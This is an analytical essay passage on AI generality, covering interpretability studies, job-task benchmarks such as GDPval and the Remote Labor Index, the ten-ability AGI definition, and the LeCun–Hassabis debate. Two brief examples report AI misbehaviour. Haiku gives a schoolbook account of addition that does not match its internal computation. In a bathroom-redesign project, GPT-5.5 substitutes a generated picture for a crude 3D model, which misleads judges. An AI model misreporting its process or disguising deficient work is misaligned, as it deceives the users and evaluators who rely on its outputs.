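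Networks can also share partial rules across many tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimates a total near 92 and one that works out that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text with no explicit sum. In a list of references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960 came out in 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements where the next time had to end in 5.

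*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports similar reuse in a 32-layer Llama model, which works out "three months after January" with the machinery it uses for ordinary addition. The researchers could swap the starting month or the number of months separately before layer 18, and the result immediately after it. Layer 18 did a major part of the computation in every task they tried.

These results weaken the argument that a model's competence is narrow because its rules are partial. A model may lack a single procedure for addition and still reuse its partial procedures in working with calendars and bibliographies. But Haiku had learned to add and to explain addition as two separate skills. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, although its internal activity showed no such step.

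### Experts inside a network

Mixture-of-experts models look more like the switch with 600 specialists. Each layer has many sub-networks, called "experts", and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The name suggests that one expert handles biology and another handles law.

In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for specialization by topic in Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. They found no clear division. Scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy went to much the same experts, and only a set of artificial mathematics problems was routed slightly differently. Routing depended more on the form of the text. For example, the indentation in computer code went to the same experts.

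*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller model with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active at a time. Its experts were more specialised. Some handled far more than their share of code or scientific papers, and some favoured particular kinds of word. How much experts specialise therefore depends on the model's design and training, and using smaller, more numerous experts may encourage it.

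Both analyses only counted which experts the tokens went to. An expert that receives most of the computer code might still be replaceable, and one that receives a little of everything might be essential for chemistry. Removing experts one at a time and testing the model on each subject would give better evidence. Even if the experts were strictly divided by topic, the topics would still share much of the network, because the experts in these models share the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.

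### Good pictures from a fragmented network

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that a network can produce excellent output even when it is badly organised internally. Their evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole image.

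Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and a program made small random changes to the networks that drew them. One series of choices produced a picture of a skull. The researchers used gradient descent, the standard training method, to teach a second network with the same layout to draw the skull, and the two pictures were almost identical.

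The researchers changed individual weights in each network. In the Picbreeder network, one change opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink, while the rest of the skull stayed intact. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. It had no single place for the skull's symmetry, for example, and had learned the two halves more or less separately. The researchers call this a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network stores one idea in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because a change to one thing disturbs others. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same fault, and that it limits their ability to generalise, create and keep learning.

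The experiment is causal, and it shows that good output does not imply good organisation. Its relevance to large models is less certain. A network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing from learning symmetry as a general idea, whereas a language model has to predict an enormous variety of text with a limited number of weights, so reusing the same machinery helps. The features that Haiku shares between languages directly contradict the strongest form of the claim, and Haiku had more of them than a smaller model did.

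Picbreeder's visitors may also have selected for good organisation without knowing it, because a network whose random changes produce sensible new pictures is more likely to have descendants. That supports the paper's view that how a network reaches a solution matters, but it also makes the skull an unusually favourable example. The partial rules for arithmetic, however, look much like fracture. Large models probably contain both kinds of organisation, and nobody has measured the proportions.

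### Inside robot models

*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) examined what happens to a model's knowledge from text and images after it learns to control a robot. It studied two open models, π0 and OpenVLA, which have only a few billion weights each. The researchers looked at which words each neuron makes more likely. Robot training had repurposed less than 25% of the neurons to predict actions. Many of the others still represented recognisable concepts, although the models no longer had to produce words.

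The team then tested whether these concepts affect movement by increasing the activity of neurons associated with words such as "slow" while the model controlled a robot, in simulation and on a real arm. The movement changed to match, which is causal evidence that a concept from language can steer an arm without further training. However, speed and direction are easy cases because robot instructions and movements often involve them. The experiment doesn't show that knowledge of, say, weather symbols could guide the arm in the same way.

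The surviving features can be consistent with the finding that some robot models can no longer hold a conversation or answer questions about pictures, because a model may keep its internal concepts but lose the connections that turn them into sentences. The count of neurons is also only a rough measure of what survived. A neuron can still correspond to the word "umbrella" even if nothing in the network uses it, and the method has trouble with concepts spread across many neurons.

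*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines the part of the network that produces the movements. It changes the wording of an instruction to π0.5 or to GR00T N1.7, another robot model, and copies internal activity from one run to another to trace where the wording takes effect. π0.5 often picked up the wrong object in MESA, Wilcox and colleagues' simulated test, and this kind of test could show whether the object's name never reached the part that moves the arm or reached it but had too little influence.

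Methods from language research don't always work on these models. The same paper cites a study of five robot models in which Grant and colleagues averaged the activity over all input positions. The averages allowed an accurate reconstruction of the activity but had lost information the robot needed to act.

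## Performance across real jobs and broad ability profiles

Customers of a general model can't see which features its tasks share, and mostly want to know whether it will do the work. Two tests from October 2025 were designed to measure this using real jobs from many fields. In the first results, the best model matched or beat professionals almost half the time on one test and 2.5% of the time on the other.

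### GDPval: products from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built by starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American economic output. Within each sector, OpenAI picked the occupations with the largest total pay, as long as at least 60% of the work was digital. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. A task takes an expert about seven hours.

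Other professionals from the same occupation saw the request and ranked the unlabelled products. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. On the 220 tasks that the team has published, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its products judged as good as or better than the human expert's. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.

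The judging was less blind than the team wanted, because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok's responses sometimes included its name, which could reveal which model had produced the work. Pairs of professionals agreed on which product was better only 71% of the time. However, OpenAI is unlikely to have rigged its own test, since a rival's model won.

GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, and more than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. A prompt that made it check its work visually eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. So GPT-5 already had some of the ability it needed but wasn't using it.

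The 2026 scores are less clear. An online news digest, *LLM Benchmark Watch*, gives a second-hand GDPval score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5 on a variant called GDPval-AA v2, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons with the other model. The ratings don't show how often either model would beat a professional.

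### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built from jobs that clients had already paid for. The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork and removed those that involve physical labour, that take a long time to show results, or that judges can't easily inspect in a web browser. They then bought samples of past work from freelancers, for an average of $41 each, and added some projects from elsewhere. After several rounds of checking, 240 projects in 23 categories remained, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis.

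The projects took professionals an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver everything the client ordered. Three people compare the result with the professional's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that at least two of the three evaluators pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or six, and GPT-5 passed 1.7%. Almost half of the products were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and about one in six had corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image making, report writing and charts.

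Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of careful judging than it looks, because nearly every project failed, and two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The judges also agreed in 56.9% of comparisons between two AI products, against 33% expected by chance, which is better evidence of careful judging.

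Scores have since risen very quickly:

| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects as the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 21.3% of them.

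Part of the rise comes from the tools, time and budgets the models were given rather than from better weights. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, and the other models had $50. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) first reported a provisional score of 16.1% for Fable 5, because American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects.

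### How one model gets 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, if the digest is right, and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare its work with a professional's and count a tie as a success, so a stricter pass mark can't explain much of the gap.

The length of the projects does not seem to explain the models' failures. When the Center for AI Safety sorted the projects by how long they had taken a person, the models did no worse on the long ones. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or programming work that would take a person hours, but they fail at some things a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down a piece of music by ear.

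The kind of work matters more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. They deliberately included much other work in their own benchmark. A report with one weak paragraph may still be better than an expert's. But a client who orders a house design wants a floor plan, a 3D model and several pictures that all show the same house, and one wrong wall can spoil the whole order.

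The agent also has to notice mistakes in its work, such as a wrong wall. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was a crude, untextured block, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and AI judges often fail at that too. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety had tuned on older models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did. It is still useful for comparing models because it ranked them in nearly the right order.

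A third test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, has 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, with results that a program can check. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes only 45.9% of them. GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%, compared with 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index. A claim that a model can do some percentage of "real work" therefore means little without the name of the test.

### What the work tests leave out

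Both tests exclude physical work by design. They cover almost nothing that a cook, an electrician or a cleaner does, so even a system with a perfect score would be untested on much of the economy. Both also exclude work that depends on talking to other people, which rules out tutoring, managing a team and part of most other jobs.

These tests also give the model a clear brief at the start. At work, finding out what the boss wants can be a large part of the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, performance fell. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that progress on such tests should go along with real usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over a whole profession.

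A small study at Epoch AI supports them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the organisation's own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI is only one employer, though, and it may be a demanding one.

The lack of physical tasks is partly a gap in the tests as well as in the models. In an announcement quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, and that it beat most systems built specifically to control robots on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. The evidence is the company's own claims and a video of selected successes. If the claims hold up, the model that leads the Remote Labor Index, a test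 of freelance work, can also handle objects, combining digital and physical skills as Gato did. The index includes no physical projects, so the model's 41.3% score can't reflect that ability.

### Ten human abilities

A tester could sample the abilities that jobs require instead of the jobs themselves. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of factor analysis of human test scores. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% would mean AGI.

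| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

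Both models scored zero on storing new memories, by far their weakest ability. Typical test questions require the model to recall the grocery list from a previous conversation, or to format a balance sheet to the standard the team discussed earlier in the week. Both models also scored zero on avoiding made-up facts, which counts as part of retrieval.

GPT-5's ability profile fits its results at work quite well. It gets full marks for reading, writing and mathematics, which help a model a lot with reports and spreadsheets. It scores zero for visual reasoning, such as mentally rotating a shape, which floor plans and 3D models constantly require. Mazeika and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, also make this connection.

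Hendrycks and colleagues scored only these two models, and the newer one, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. Its successors may do better in the areas where it was weak, as the newer freelance results suggest for visual work.

The researchers weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but other weights are just as defensible. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 74%. The weights within each ability matter too. Adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback alone, is worth only 1% of the total, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. Chollet's definition is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, so under it this test would deserve far more weight.

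Another problem is that the ten abilities describe how people differ from one another, and models may differ in other ways. For example, most of the narrower abilities that Ilić and Gignac expected in language models didn't appear. One advantage of using a list made for people, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, is that a developer can't quietly drop the abilities its model lacks. But the same paper notes that the score measures coverage of many domains without requiring that abilities transfer to new conditions. Like the work tests, the list omits physical skills, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind separately from its "actuators or sensors".

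### Same average, different systems

A total score also doesn't show how evenly a system performs across abilities. One system could score 60% by getting 6 out of 10 on each of ten abilities, while another could reach the same total by getting 10 out of 10 on six of them and zero on the other four.

Now suppose that every job needs three of the ten abilities, and that all combinations are equally common. If a job requires at least 5 out of 10 on each of its three abilities, the even system can do every job. The uneven system can do only those that avoid its four gaps:

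$$\frac{\binom{6}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = \frac{20}{120} = \frac{1}{6}$$

If jobs require 8 out of 10 instead, the even system can do none of them, while the uneven one can still do a sixth of them. An employer with easy but varied work would want the even system, while one with difficult work in a few fields would want the uneven one.

The geometric mean penalises gaps. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so the even system stays at 60% and the uneven one drops to zero. GPT-5 would also get zero, because its memory score is zero. That seems too harsh for a model with so many uses, but the ordinary average is too lenient, since a system could reach 90% without remembering anything from one day to the next.

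The two averages don't show which system would learn an eleventh ability faster. The system with even scores might be unable to improve at any ability, while the one with uneven scores might fill a gap after an afternoon of practice.

### Does uneven performance disprove generality?

Critics of AI often conclude from a list of surprising failures alone that a system isn't general. By that reasoning, people aren't general either, a conclusion Yann LeCun accepts.

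In December 2025, on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS". He argued that the term refers to human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He had made this point before, in the debate over Gato and in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

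In the same post, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain is general because its architecture could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary. He agreed that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything, but said that person would be hopelessly inefficient at most of it.

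LeCun and Hassabis agree that no real system is good at everything and that people can learn a great deal. They disagree about whether to call this "general". LeCun is right that efficiency matters, because an ability that would take a million years to exercise is useless. But Hassabis's use of the word is closer to what most people mean when they call a person's intelligence general. According to Fortune (2026), he said in January 2026 that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, so he was not defending current AI.

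LeCun has since co-written a paper that proposes replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. The new term replaces generality with adaptability, which brings him closer to Chollet.

In December 2024, after an OpenAI model did well on the first ARC-AGI test, Chollet wrote that AGI will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A model could meet this standard and still be worse than an expert at many things, but it couldn't keep failing at things anyone can pick up. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that such tasks are getting harder to find.

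Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because a user can't tell a model something and expect it to remember after the task ends. He said this before most of the models in the freelance ranking existed, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 received their zeros for the same weakness.

The failures in the work tests support the claim that no system is good at everything, but they are much weaker evidence that a system can't learn. Almost any single person would also fail most of the 240 freelance projects. Few architects, for example, could animate an advertisement or separate a singer's voice from a backing track. But an architect could take a course in animation, so we don't conclude from these failures that her intelligence is narrow.

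Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index can show whether a model could do the equivalent, because every project starts afresh. A small change would make them more informative. For a kind of project the model fails, such as floor plans, testers could give it ten old plans with a client's corrections, then check whether its eleventh plan is better and whether it still draws good plans a month later without the examples. A model whose eleventh plan was better would have learned within the job. If the improvement had disappeared a month later, the model would have the weakness Karpathy describes, although a harness that kept good notes might make up for it. If the model improved only after its developer had trained it on thousands of floor plans, that would look much more like another narrow competence.

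The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% doesn't show which of these is happening. Because 230 of the index's projects are private, memorised answers are unlikely to explain the rise. But as with ARC-AGI-3, developers may have trained newer models on similar work.

Models have coped with apparently new tasks in individual cases. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes telling Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colour of each key, and wrote six games. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", and his definition covers only intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. The case shows that a model with large gaps elsewhere can work out how to use a device nobody had explained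 to it. But one success by an enthusiastic tester can't establish how often this works, and programming is the field in which developers have trained their models most heavily.
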